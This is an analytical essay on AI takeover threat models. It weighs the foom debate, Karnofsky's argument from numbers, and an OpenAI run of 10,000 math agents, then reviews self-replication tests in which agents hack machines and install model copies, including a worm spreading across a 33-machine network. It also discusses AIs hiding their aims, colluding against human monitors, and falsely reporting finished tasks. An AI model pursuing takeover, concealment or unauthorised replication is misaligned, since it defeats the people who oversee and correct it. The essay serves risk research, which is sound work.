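Greater intelligence doesn't automatically bring power. Bostrom pointed out that a fairly small improvement in brains gave humans dominance over other animals. The computer scientist Ernest Davis replied that the much larger growth in brains before humans appeared had no such effect. Perhaps a superintelligence would be smarter than people without dominating them, as an elephant is smarter than a mouse but doesn't dominate it. One participant in the reading group noted that human abilities have grown enormously in the past 20,000 years, and that changes in intelligence can't explain this growth. Most of it came from knowledge that people accumulated and passed on.

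This weakens the comparison with human evolution, but it also suggests how an AI could do better than an isolated genius. It would begin with much of that accumulated knowledge, in an economy that offers it work. *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (Sotala, 2016) describes economic incentives that lead people to turn over control to AI step by step. These incentives get stronger as AI makes up more of the economy, and AI could gain control this way without a conflict.

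An adviser can also gain power through other people's conflicts. Fox cited Hernán Cortés and Francisco Pizarro, who conquered American empires with a few hundred men each. Others objected that disease and large numbers of local allies explained much of their success. Daniel Kokotajlo answered that an AI would have allies too. Its takeover might look like a war between human factions, one of which took strategic advice from the AI. The conquests are a poor measure of what strategy alone can do, because nobody can separate its effects from those of smallpox.

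Even a superb plan may need a laboratory or a factory. In a discussion at Understanding AI, one participant gives the example of a million fast AI systems designing a rocket. They would finish the design much sooner than human engineers, but someone would still have to build and test the rocket. If a share f of a project's time goes on physical work that AI can't speed up, the project can become at most 1/f times as fast. When building and testing take 40 per cent of the time, even instant design makes the project only two and a half times as fast. *Contra EY* adds that an AI would depend on imperfect human hands for its research for a very long time.

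In the planning account, people provide those hands willingly. A company that trusts its adviser will build what the adviser recommends and run the experiments it asks for. A better planner can also reduce f by choosing more informative experiments. Much influence also comes from contracts, software, money and persuasion, which require little physical work.

Still, people can withdraw what they provide. The reading group discussed a hypothetical AI that gathered a large part of the world's wealth by trading shares, and one participant thought governments would shut the stock markets before they tolerated this. The researcher Paul Christiano similarly said that an economically dominant firm was more likely to have its assets confiscated than to get away with stealing everyone else's. A system whose influence depends on people's consent therefore has to stay useful to them or hide what it is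 doing.

Access may also matter more than strategy. Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, notes that whoever controls a nuclear power's arsenal could start a world war without any superhuman ability. If people gave a mediocre AI that much authority, the mistake would be delegating it, and a better planner would make that mistake worse.

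### Whether a lead can outgrow its rivals

The third premise usually relies on the feedback loop behind Good's intelligence explosion, in which each AI system helps to build a better one. Yudkowsky calls this cognitive reinvestment in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. The outcome depends on the rate of return, as it does when reinvesting money.

Suppose that a system's research ability takes a year to double for the first time. If each doubling takes half as long as the one before, ten doublings take about two years. If every doubling takes a year, they take ten. But if the easiest discoveries come first and each doubling takes one and a half times as long as the last, ten doublings take about 113 years. A general version writes ability as A and its growth as

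dA/dt = kAʳ

where k sets the pace and r measures how strongly ability feeds back into research. Doubling times shrink if r is above 1, stay constant if it equals 1, and lengthen if it is lower. The existence of a loop therefore doesn't establish that there will be an explosion.

In 2008 Yudkowsky debated the subject with the economist Robin Hanson in blog posts later collected as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" was their word for a very rapid rise in an AI's abilities. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Hanson thought the AI revolution would be gradual, with many people improving many technologies.

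Hanson opened with an imaginary company called UberTool, which uses its tools to improve its tools and keeps the results secret until it can dominate most industries. He asked what would convince an investor that this could work. The nearest real case he knew was that of Douglas Engelbart, who saw in the early 1960s that computers could help people build better computer tools. Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and never displaced anyone. Hanson argued that this happened because good tools require thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

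He also listed conditions that affect how far a leader can get ahead. Leaked information, shared standards and dependence on other firms keep competitors close together. A leader pulls away more easily if quality depends on a few crucial design choices. Yudkowsky accepted the list but added "recursivity", meaning how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work. He thought recursivity and the advantage that early wins give in later rounds explained why human brains took over the world and Engelbart's team did not.

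Hanson estimated that an AI that rose from insignificance to world domination in a week would have to multiply its capability by more than 10²⁰. He thought that dozens of factors usually develop together and add up to ordinary exponential growth, with rare jumps to a faster rate. Yudkowsky replied that he did not expect anything so sudden. He expected that it would take some years of work to reach a critical point, and that the AI would then improve between a hundredfold and a millionfold before it had advanced nanotechnology, with more growth after that. A two-year rise would be fast enough for his argument. Hanson observed that if people noticed the AI after one year, they would have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky thought two years of secrecy would be difficult but not unheard of.

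Yudkowsky and Hanson never agreed about diminishing returns. Yudkowsky argued that human thinking has so many visible flaws that an AI could go well beyond it just by correcting them. He estimated that scientists could do the thinking part of their work at least a thousand times faster if none of that thinking were wasted. Hanson answered that noticing a car's bumper is too heavy doesn't teach anyone how to build a car. He seems right on this narrow point, because visible flaws show that improvement is possible but are little guide to how quickly anyone will find the improvements.

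Much of this came from a disagreement about what intelligence consists of. Yudkowsky thought it was mostly architecture, which depends on a few deep insights that one project might have first. Hanson put more weight on accumulated content. Language models have so far fit Hanson's view better, since they learn from vast amounts of human writing and several companies have reached similar levels of capability within months of one another.

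A short lag between the leading AI and its followers is reassuring only while growth is slow. Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by four months. With that lag, a leader whose ability doubles every year would be about 1.3 times as capable as its followers. If its ability doubled every month, it would be 16 times as capable, and if it doubled every week, more than 100,000 times. The lag might shrink if followers used similar AI for their own research, or lengthen if the leader stopped selling its best model and publishing its methods.

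Christiano also thought that the outcome depended on speed. He calculated that a project with a billion-dollar budget would still be smaller than the world's armed forces after becoming 1,000 times as productive, and would produce only a modest fraction of the world's output after becoming 10,000 times as productive. It could gain a decisive advantage if the change came quickly and surprised everyone, or if something it already owned suddenly became much more valuable. A company with 0.01 per cent of the world's resources might then hold 90 per cent. Grace pointed out that until a system does most of its own improving, the improvements come mainly from outside, which suggests that the rest of the world is advancing almost as fast.

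### Hidden aims and who might notice them

Yudkowsky and Soares define intelligence as prediction plus steering, where steering is the ability to bring about chosen outcomes. In *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, an online supplement to their book, they argue that training improves predictions much more reliably than aims. A developer can score a forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. If the chance of rain is 80 per cent, a forecaster who says 80 per cent scores −0.50 on average. One who says 50 per cent scores −0.69, and one who says 99 per cent scores −0.93. The most accurate forecast scores highest on average, so capable systems with the same information tend towards the same answer.

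No comparable score exists for aims. Two generals on opposite sides of a war can be equally skilled, and making either more skilled won't bring their goals together. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that an AI can become more capable without its aims getting any closer to what people want.

Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* objects that this definition assumes what it should prove. An economist can understand markets without directing them, and Google Maps predicts traffic but can't clear it. Steering also requires feedback, memory, persistent goals and some means of acting. The supplement answers that good prediction often requires steering. A scientist, for example, has to plan experiments and change them when something goes wrong. Developers have also been adding several of the missing parts by giving models memory and tools and running them as agents. Still, *Reason*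 is right that a definition can't show that a system pursues one aim for years. The supplement's own example of skilled steering, the chess program Stockfish, has no goals outside chess.

If a system did have such an aim, other systems might expose it. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro proposed in 2007 that humans and many AI systems should live under a kind of constitution. People might think too slowly to monitor the AI systems, but the systems could monitor one another. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (Beren, 2026) considers a fairly stable balance among many competing and cooperating AIs as an alternative to one dominant system. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends distributing data centres among democratic countries and giving many parties access to the best AI, to help keep power spread out.

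In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, another supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that AI systems could cooperate without including humans. The AIs might inspect one another's workings to check for honesty, or jointly build a successor that represented them all. People couldn't take part because they couldn't tell a trustworthy design from a fraudulent one. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the resulting arrangement to a city whose laws put mice in charge of its human residents, and they don't expect the mice to keep real power for long. They concede that it is hard to say whether a single dominant AI will emerge.

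The mouse comparison assumes that people have already fallen hopelessly behind. Checks would have to work earlier, when a system is somewhat better than its overseers at some tasks and worse at others. An auditor with access to its records might then catch it, even if no auditor could catch its successor ten years later. The faster a system's lead grows, the less time it must keep its aims hidden.

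The checks also have to be independent. Yudkowsky and Soares count any number of instances as a single AI if they work towards the same end, so a company that has one copy of a model audit another may learn very little. Using rival companies' models would be better, but *Could a company overpower nations* notes that keeping several companies evenly matched is in tension with reducing the risk of an AI takeover.

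### A persuader that plans one day ahead

A system could have one of these abilities without the others. For example, a chatbot could be extraordinarily persuasive but choose each action only for its effects by midnight. It would remember earlier conversations, but it would never give up something today to gain more next month. It wouldn't be a superior planner, because it wouldn't choose long courses of action.

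A chatbot could gain lasting influence even if it aimed each day only to have as many people as possible following its advice by midnight. If it adds 1 per cent a day and loses nobody, its following grows almost 38-fold in a year. Neither the chatbot nor anyone else needs to plan this growth, because the people it persuades one day recommend it to others the next. Whether the growth runs away depends on whether others can win people back faster than the chatbot gains them.

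People could also do an AI system's planning for it. *Superintelligence 8* raises the possibility that a system with exceptional social manipulation could get human AI researchers to help it gain the abilities it lacks. A chatbot with a one-day horizon would do this only if recruiting them also helped it within that day, so it might never make the effort. However, a person with longer-term plans could exploit the chatbot and gain persuasive power that most schemers lack.

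The chatbot's short horizon would make it easier to stop. It wouldn't hold back a suspicious request today to seem trustworthy next month, or accept a small defeat to prevent an investigation. People would probably notice it sooner than they would notice a patient planner, though by then many might not want to do anything about it.

This case shows that the thinking account covers more than superior planning. Persuasion alone could start a feedback loop if each day's gains made the next day's easier, but someone who tested only how far ahead the chatbot plans would conclude that it was harmless.

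## Whether many copies add up to better thinking

If enough copies of a modest model could plan as well as one brilliant model, it would be hard to separate replication from cognition as the driver of runaway AI influence. Companies already work a little like this. Several thousand employees of an aircraft maker can together design an airliner that none of them could design alone. If copies combine in the same way, making more of them also improves their thinking, and a test of whether a model can copy itself is partly a test of how well it might come to plan.

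### Speed, numbers and quality

*Superintelligence 5*, Katja Grace's notes for a reading group on Bostrom's book, summarises his three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds working together, and improves when it gains members or organises them better. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people can't do in practice, much as people can do things that other animals can't.

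Copying a model adds members, so it belongs with the collective form, but it doesn't automatically produce a collective superintelligence. Bostrom's definition, reproduced in EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence*, requires the whole group to vastly outperform every existing mind or organisation across many very general domains. AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent* describes today's corporations as strong examples of collective intelligence that still fall short of that standard. A hundred thousand copies answering emails separately are no closer to meeting it than the same number of clerks working separately.

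Grace suspects that a fast mind can do anything a comparable group can do, at least as well. A group has to split the task into parts that its members can do at the same time, and it spends more effort on communication. For example, someone who worked ten times as fast would find a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, while ten ordinary people searching separately would be only a little faster than one. Groups do bring together different kinds of knowledge, but Grace points out that a single fast system could try different approaches one after another.

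Groups can also be slow to react. If somebody steals chewing gum from a Target store, an employee can respond, but no faster than anyone else could. Target's intelligence as an organisation went into the procedures that put the employee there, which may have taken months to work out.

Copies of a model would have some advantages over a human workforce. A new copy starts with all the skills of the original, whereas a company spends years training new staff. Bostrom also expected that duplicates could have goals well aligned with one another's and, for some kinds of AI, share memories. Such a workforce would lose less time to rivalry and handovers, so judging copies by human organisations may underestimate what they could do together.

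### Karnofsky's argument from numbers

In 2022 Holden Karnofsky argued on his blog, Cold Takes, that AI systems no smarter than people could defeat humanity if there were enough of them. He thought Bostrom's cognitive superpowers would be dangerous but not necessary for this. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, he compares the systems to highly skilled humans on another planet who are about as numerous as we are, multiply quickly, and try to bring down civilisation using only the internet. He argues that anyone who would worry about those people should worry about an equally large population of AIs without bodies.

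His estimate of that population relies on the fact that training a model takes far more computing than running it. He adapted figures from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, which measures computing in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic. He assumed that a human-level system would take 10³⁰ FLOP to train and 10¹⁴ FLOP per second to run. The computing that trained the system could therefore run it for

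10³⁰ / 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds

A year has about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds, so this is roughly 300 million years of work, or 300 million copies working for one year. That many copies would be more than 1,000 times the workforce of Intel or Google and about 6 per cent of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to rent more hardware and find ways to fit more copies onto each machine, which could raise their number into the billions.

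The number of copies depends only on the ratio between the computing used to train the system and the computing needed to run each copy. If training took 10²⁷ FLOP, with the computing needed per copy unchanged, 300,000 copies could run for a year, which is closer to the size of a large company than a large country. Karnofsky chose figures for a system that arrives around 2036. He assumed that running it would take a tenth of the computing in Cotra's central estimate, and that ten times her central estimate would be available for training by then. He thought that her central assumptions, which imply a later arrival, would give an even larger population.

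Some of these inputs look different now. The cost of running a copy no longer depends only on the model, because a model can do better by using more computing on each task. *Agents running in parallel get there faster*, a newsletter letter about AI agents, describes running many agents at once as another way to improve performance. A developer therefore has to choose between many cheap copies and fewer that think for longer. On the other hand, a given level of ability has become cheaper to run, as Epoch AI's finding about gaming graphics cards shows. Training and running also overlap more than in Karnofsky's simplified picture, where the chips become available once training ends. OpenAI put a model to work in September 2026 while still training it, so training and use needed computing at the same time.

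Karnofsky assumes that the copies would coordinate against humanity and leaves the question of why for later. He relies on the same assumption to answer people who expect rival AI systems to keep one another in check. If the systems are willing to work together, he says, what matters is their total number and resources compared with ours. His only discussion of how they would coordinate is a footnote suggesting that they could email each other. Three hundred million workers would also need to agree on a plan, divide it up and notice when it is failing, which is harder than sending messages. We can't tell from Karnofsky's arithmetic whether they would manage that.

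The population also doesn't have to copy itself. Karnofsky expects people to create most of the copies because the copies are profitable. Although his argument is about the number of copies, a model could end up in the situation he describes without ever having copied its own weights.

### Why ten thousand copies aren't ten thousand times as good

Just as slow physical work limits how quickly AI could finish a rocket, steps that have to wait for others limit how much extra copies can help. The computer scientist Gene Amdahl made this point about computer processors in 1967. If a share s of the work has to happen in sequence and n copies divide the rest equally, they finish

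S(n) = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/n)

times as fast as one copy would. Suppose a job takes one copy 1,000 hours and 5 per cent of it has to happen in sequence. However many copies join in, those 50 hours remain.

| Copies | Hours to finish | Speed compared with one copy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1 |
| 10 | 145 | 6.9 times |
| 100 | 59.5 | 16.8 times |
| 10,000 | 50.1 | Just under 20 times |

Going from 100 copies to 10,000 saves only nine hours. A model that ran ten times as fast would also shorten the sequential steps, so 100 copies of it would finish in about six hours. Neither a faster model nor more copies would shorten the wait for a regulator's reply or next month's board meeting.

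Amdahl's law applies to a job of fixed size. Extra copies can also take on a larger job, or try many approaches when only one has to work. If each copy makes one independent attempt with a 1-in-1,000 chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 10 per cent with 100 copies and almost certain with 10,000. But copies of one model are not fully independent. If training left the model with a blind spot that hides the right approach, all 10,000 copies may miss that approach.

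Shared mistakes also make it less useful to ask many copies for an opinion. Suppose n copies forecast the result of an election and someone averages their answers. If the errors of any two copies have a correlation of ρ (0 if they are unrelated, 1 if they are identical), the average is as accurate as that of

1 / (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

independent forecasters of the same skill. This is Amdahl's formula with ρ in place of s. With ρ at 0.05, 10,000 copies are worth about 20 independent forecasters, and with ρ at 0.5 they are worth two. These correlations are invented. Giving copies different information and instructions should reduce the real one, but they would still have the same weights.

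Coordination takes effort too. Ten workers form 45 pairs who might need to talk, while 10,000 form about 50 million. Organisations cope by dividing people into teams and passing summaries between them, but summaries leave things out. Research suggests that coordination strongly affects how well human groups perform. AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* describes a 2010 study in which groups solved visual puzzles, negotiated over limited resources and played checkers against a computer. Groups that did well at one task tended to do well at others, and their performance depended more on how well members coordinated than on their average or highest intelligence.

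Science may be the largest example of many minds working on shared problems, and its record is discouraging. In the discussion under *Superintelligence 5*, Phil Goetz reported that significant advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000, while the number of scientists probably rose about as much. He blamed the way science is organised, because researchers can read only a tiny part of what others write. Others thought earlier scientists had made the easier discoveries. A physicist who worked on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, said each experiment in the field had to be much harder than the last. But the physicist doubted that science would progress as quickly now if it shrank to its size in the 1700s.

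Poor organisation and a shortage of easy discoveries would both produce the same decline in famous discoveries, so counting them can't settle which explanation is right. Better software might fix poor organisation, but copies would run out of easy discoveries just as people do.

### The Navier–Stokes run

OpenAI provided a much more direct test in September 2026, when it used about 10,000 copies of an unreleased model to solve one of the best-known open problems in mathematics. The problem concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, mathematicians had not known whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time. The copies proved that it can, even if the fluid starts at rest and the outside force acting on it is smooth. Lean, a program that checks each step of a proof, confirmed the result.

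OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that on 1 September the company set groups of agents to work on every open Millennium Prize problem, each of which carries a $1 million prize. The agents could run code, read a saved copy of the internet and send messages within their own group. Some groups tried to prove that fluids always stay smooth, while others tried to prove the opposite. OpenAI also gave the agents easier problems. Nearly 100 agents took about 50 hours to solve one of these, a related problem about fluids without friction, which the Euler equations describe.

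The company's staff then decided that Navier–Stokes was the most promising target. They moved agents to it from other problems and gave them the Euler solution. They encouraged the groups to try different approaches, and later used OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, to collect the best ideas from each group and pass them to the others. When a further-trained version of the model became available, they switched the agents to it. The agents produced the proof about 88 hours after the first of them started. Another OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, took another 17 hours to put it into a form that Lean could check.

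If all 10,000 agents had worked throughout, they would have put in 880,000 hours, or about a century of work for one agent. They produced roughly 130 billion tokens (the short pieces of text that a language model writes) and sent 2.7 million messages, which is only about 270 per agent, or three an hour. If each message went to one recipient, no more than about one pair in 20 communicated directly. The agents seem to have avoided the worst coordination problems by mostly working separately, with some help from people who decided what to share.

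The run shows that many copies can do more than repeat simple tasks. Together they produced a long argument in which every step had to be right, on a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. But mathematics suits this way of working unusually well. Groups can explore different approaches at the same time, only one has to succeed, and a program can reject a faulty proof even if every copy believes it. No program can check a plan to win over a government in this way, and the government can change its mind.

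It is harder to tell how much the number of agents contributed, because OpenAI reported no run with 1,000 agents, or with 10,000 copies of an older model. The agents did a century of work in 88 hours, but much of it may have gone into dead ends and repetition, so the gain in speed may be smaller than it sounds. A single agent might have found the proof after a year, or never. Comparing the run with the Euler result doesn't help much either, because Navier–Stokes was a different problem, the agents started with the Euler solution, and the model improved along the way.

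Some of the thinking also came from people. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, the work relied heavily on a strategy developed by the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. They had combined infinitely many well-behaved solutions into one that reaches infinite speed, but only with an outside force that was not smooth. The agents made the force smooth. OpenAI started the project after hearing rumours about related work by Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work, but Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that it can't rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models.

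Later results came from far fewer people, though perhaps not from fewer copies. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) lists three that appeared in November. Alpöge and Buckmaster, with heavy use of AI, proved that a fluid with friction can reach infinite speed without any outside force. They and Matei Coiculescu proved the same for a fluid without friction. Alpöge also used an internal AI model to prove the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, which extends a famous conjecture about prime numbers. In *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, Williams (2026) calls the new Navier–Stokes result stronger than OpenAI's and puts the Riemann proof at 17 million lines of computer-checkable code. These results show that one to three people can now direct work of this kind,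 but they can't show that a few copies are enough, because neither account gives the number of agents involved.

OpenAI's run also allows a rough check on Karnofsky's arithmetic. OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck estimated that the computing cost several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine. If the figure was $4.4 million, each agent cost about $5 an hour, or $44,000 for a year of continuous work. At that price, Karnofsky's 300 million copies would cost about $13 trillion a year, far more than any company could pay. If the price fell by 99%, they would cost $130 billion a year, which only the richest companies and governments could consider. But these agents may well be better than the human-level workers he had in mind, at least at mathematics, so fewer might be enough.

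The run is not evidence that a model could assemble such a workforce on its own. OpenAI decided how many copies to run, paid for them, kept them isolated and monitored, and could have stopped them at any time. Copies that had spread to other people's machines would have slower connections and could lose machines mid-task, so they would do research less well than the same number of copies in a data centre.

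### How skill and numbers produce each other

Bostrom thought the three forms of superintelligence would differ in the tasks they could do directly, but that each could eventually build the others. A large enough group of researchers could design a better mind, and a brilliant mind could make copies of itself or design faster hardware. Which form comes first may therefore make little difference in the long run, but it matters in the meantime because people have to stop the process before one form produces the next.

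Spreading against resistance takes skill, whether the AI's own or someone else's. Karnofsky considers a world in which people let human-level AI use only a tiny part of the available computing. He quotes the researcher Carl Shulman, who describes such a world as "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". A single AI could become a large population there, but it would first have to break into enough servers to run a few copies and find people willing to help it. The scarce resource would be the ability to break in, as the GovAI report found for worms, though a person or a stronger model could supply it.

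A good planner might decide to copy itself. Copies could work on several parts of a plan at once, and some might survive if people shut down the original. But they need computing power, and anyone who discovers one may start looking for the rest. The trusted adviser from the opening scenario might do better to recommend that its company buy more computers. The company would then pay for the extra copies and run them openly, so a test for unauthorised copying would not flag them.

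Replication and cognition are therefore better understood as two inputs to influence than as separate dangers. The distinction matters only for identifying which one is scarce at a given time. Small open-weight models have plenty of possible hosts but, in Anthropic's tests on cheap devices, lacked the skill to take them over, so greater ability would matter more for them than another million suitable machines. The most capable closed models are closer to having the skill, but their weights are private and few machines could run them. Theft of the weights would remove the first obstacle, and cheaper chips would gradually remove the second.

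In September, OpenAI could put 10,000 copies of its new model on one problem within days. The model's training had begun only on 28 August, and OpenAI cites its sudden improvement as one reason for starting the project. This suggests that better thinking had been the scarce input, although only a run with 10,000 copies of the older model could have confirmed it.

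## What tests of self-replication measure and have found

Researchers can test in a laboratory whether a lack of skill still limits AI self-replication. In 2023 they gave agents small tasks related to copying themselves, and by 2026 they were letting a worm spread through a network of 33 machines. Success rates have risen steeply, but each study defines success differently, so a model could do well in one and fail another.

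### Testing the parts

The first tests of ARA came from the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit whose evaluation team later became the independent organization METR. Its researchers thought existing benchmarks gave little information about danger because they consisted of short, self-contained exercises such as multiple-choice questions. They built four simple agents from OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude and gave them 12 tasks that a system might face if it had to survive and spread without help. The agents completed only the easiest ones. The team warned that these results gave little reassurance about the next generation of models, and that even the same models might do much better with further training.

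In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published *RepliBench*, a much larger set of tasks. Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues worked backwards from successful replication to the abilities it would require. They concluded that a system would need to obtain a model's weights, get a copy running on a new computer, acquire money or computing power, and keep its access to the computer for a long time. They divided these four abilities into 20 families of tasks, with 86 tasks in total.

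The best model they tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored over 50 per cent on 15 of the 20 families, and on 9 of the 20 in their hardest versions. The score is the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, that chance is

1 − (1 − p)¹⁰

which passes 50 per cent when p is only about 6.7 per cent. A model could therefore reach the mark on a task that it fails 14 times out of 15. This is a reasonable way to look for danger, since an agent that can keep trying may need only one success. It is a poor guide to how often the agent would get through a long sequence of such tasks.

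Failing a test of one part of replication is stronger evidence than passing it. If replication requires all four abilities, a model that lacks one of them can't replicate, however good it is at the others. AISI makes this claim in its public summary of *RepliBench*, but explicitly declines to claim that a model with all four abilities can replicate. An agent that can do every part separately still has to do them in order, carry information from each step to the next and repair its earlier mistakes. If an agent had one try at each of four stages and a 50 per cent chance of success at each, it would complete all four only about 6 per cent of the time.

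Inferring safety from failure is also uncertain, partly because the list of necessary parts may be wrong. AISI qualifies its claim with the words "under the model we are considering". For example, every model failed an identity check modelled on those that financial firms require of new customers. That would seriously hinder a system that had to earn money and rent computers, but a worm that runs on other people's machines doesn't need a bank account. Similarly, an open-weight model doesn't need to steal its own weights.

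Some of the failures may also reflect reluctance rather than inability, and different training could remove that reluctance. AISI found that some models reported finishing a task without having done anything. Others refused once they had identified the setting as a simulation, or skipped steps that seemed unethical.

Measured self-replication capability rose from 5 per cent in 2023 to 60 per cent in 2025, according to a December 2025 AISI report quoted in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*. A single percentage doesn't show which parts of the task models still fail, and if every part is necessary, one persistent failure matters more than the average. Earlier in 2025, models were weakest at getting copies to run on new machines and keeping access to them.

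### Copying with access already granted

OpenAI and Google had reported that their models could complete only a few of the sub-tasks involved in replication. Pan and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai suspected that testing sub-tasks separately made models look safer than they were, so they had AI systems attempt the entire replication on a machine the systems could already access. A trial counted as a success if the new copy's model and scaffolding were both running and responded to messages.

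Of the 32 systems, 11 replicated themselves, and none of those used a model that was among the best at the time. Success rose from 10 per cent of trials for a model with 14 billion weights to 70 per cent for one with 123 billion. These percentages are imprecise because each system had only ten trials. One success in ten is compatible with a true rate of about 2 to 40 per cent, and seven in ten with a rate of about 40 to 89 per cent.

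Size probably wasn't the only cause of the difference. All the models with 123 billion weights came from Mistral, while those with about 14 billion came from Microsoft and Alibaba. One of Alibaba's models also reached 70 per cent with only 32 billion weights. Pan and colleagues found that self-replication appeared only in models above a certain score on a general benchmark, and that it correlated most strongly with reasoning, language and the ability to follow instructions. Tests of self-replication may therefore partly measure general competence.

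An earlier Fudan paper covered only two models, with success rates of 50 and 90 per cent. *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line?*, a forum response to that paper, noted statistical gaps but added that controlled experiments on models of varying ability could provide rich data. The study of 32 systems comes closer to such an experiment.

The main weakness of Pan and colleagues' test is that it gave the systems access. Installing software on a machine you are allowed to use is routine work for a technician. Some trials still succeeded when the researchers made the job harder by leaving out software, restricting the network and providing too little disk space. This shows that the systems could deal with surprises, but no trial included someone at the receiving end trying to keep the copy out.

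### Breaking in as well

Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, added the missing step in May 2026. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, an agent had to break into another machine and then set up a working copy of a model there. The table gives results for seven of the models and excludes runs in which the model refused the task.

| Model | Took control of the machine | Produced a working copy |
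|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 100% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 81% |
| Qwen3.5, 35 billion weights | 36% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6, 35 billion weights | 81% | 13% |
| Qwen3.5, 122 billion weights | 64% | 19% |
| Qwen3.6, 27 billion weights | 58% | 33% |

Success rose from 6 per cent with the oldest of the three Claude models, released in May 2025, to 81 per cent with the newest, released in February 2026. All of the improvement came after the hacking stage, because the targets were so easy that even the oldest model took control every time. It usually failed later, during the long process of moving a large model and getting it to run. OpenAI's models made a similar jump, from no successes with GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 to 33 per cent with GPT-5.4.

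The Claude and GPT models installed copies of Qwen, an open-weight family from Alibaba, rather than themselves, because they are closed models with no access to their own weights. The 81 per cent therefore measures skill at installing another company's model on a hacked machine. The Palisade team reasonably used the closed models' results to estimate what open-weight models might soon be able to do.

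The Qwen models did copy their own weights. The one with 27 billion weights matched GPT-5.4 while running on a single data-centre chip, and it is small enough to run on the best consumer graphics cards. It also succeeded more often than the largest Qwen model in the test, which had more than four times as many weights, so size appears to be an unreliable guide to which open models need watching.

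Refusals also greatly affect these rates. The largest Qwen model refused in 77 of 124 runs and succeeded in 9 of the other 47, which gives the 19 per cent. Its success rate across all runs is 7 per cent. Counting refusals lowers GPT-5.4's rate from 33 to 15 per cent. Because a refusal shows what a model was willing to do on that occasion, it is right to exclude refusals when testing capability. An estimate of how often a request like this one succeeds should include them, but it could change easily, since the same models refused some requests and complied with others.

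The researchers then tested whether a copy could make another copy. The largest Qwen model succeeded in 19 per cent of runs at the first step, 9 per cent when a copy attacked a second machine, and 6 per cent when a copy of that copy attacked a third. Each step used a different target, so the decline doesn't necessarily mean the copies were worse than the original. They took control of their targets in 94 and 96 per cent of runs, compared with 64 per cent for the original, but failed more often when setting up the next copy. In most of these runs, the researchers' software started each new step. When the agent had to start the next copy itself, only 2 of 32 runs produced a working one.

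If every agent had just one try, all three steps would succeed about once in a thousand runs, but a real worm would keep trying. For R to exceed 1 at a 19 per cent success rate, a copy has to attack more than five suitable machines before someone removes it. At 6 per cent, it has to attack about 17. Successful copying took 30 to 60 minutes, so if failures take no longer, a copy could make 17 attempts within a day.

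Finding 17 suitable machines might be the bigger difficulty. The Palisade team thinks this search is probably the main bottleneck, but did not test it. The agents in its study already knew where their target was, and the target had a single simple flaw and no defences. Outside the laboratory, an agent would have to find machines that are reachable, badly protected and equipped with powerful enough chips, which few servers on the internet have.

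One demonstration used ordinary rented machines. Over 2 hours and 41 minutes, the Qwen model with 27 billion weights started in Canada and made three successive copies of itself, in the United States, Finland and India, without human help. The researchers then stopped the experiment, though the last copy could have continued. This single run shows that a chain is possible on weak targets, but not how often one would succeed.

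### Spreading through a network

Guan and colleagues gave their prototype worm a network to explore instead of a single target. In each of 15 runs, it started on one machine in an isolated network with 33 others and ran for seven days. On average, it correctly identified weaknesses on 31.3 machines, took control of 23.1 and placed working agents on 20.4, or 62 per cent of the network. The longest chains reached seven generations. They also report that the worm took control of 73.8 per cent of the network, but 23.1 out of 33 is 70 per cent. The higher figure comes from dividing 23.1 by the 31.3 machines with identified weaknesses.

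The worm took control in 44 per cent of its attempts, and two-thirds of the failures came from faulty code rather than a badly chosen approach. It made up for failures because other copies would try the same machine again. Even so, 30 per cent of the machines had still not been captured after a week. If every attempt had an independent 44 per cent chance of success, five attempts per machine would capture about 94 per cent of them. Some machines were harder to capture than others, and sending more copies of the same model often didn't help.

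The number of infected machines rose at a fairly steady rate at first, not exponentially, and then slowed as the easy targets ran out. A network of 33 machines is too small to show what would happen with millions of hosts available, so this result neither confirms nor refutes the fear of explosive growth. But 20 copies in a week is not a sound basis for projecting such growth.

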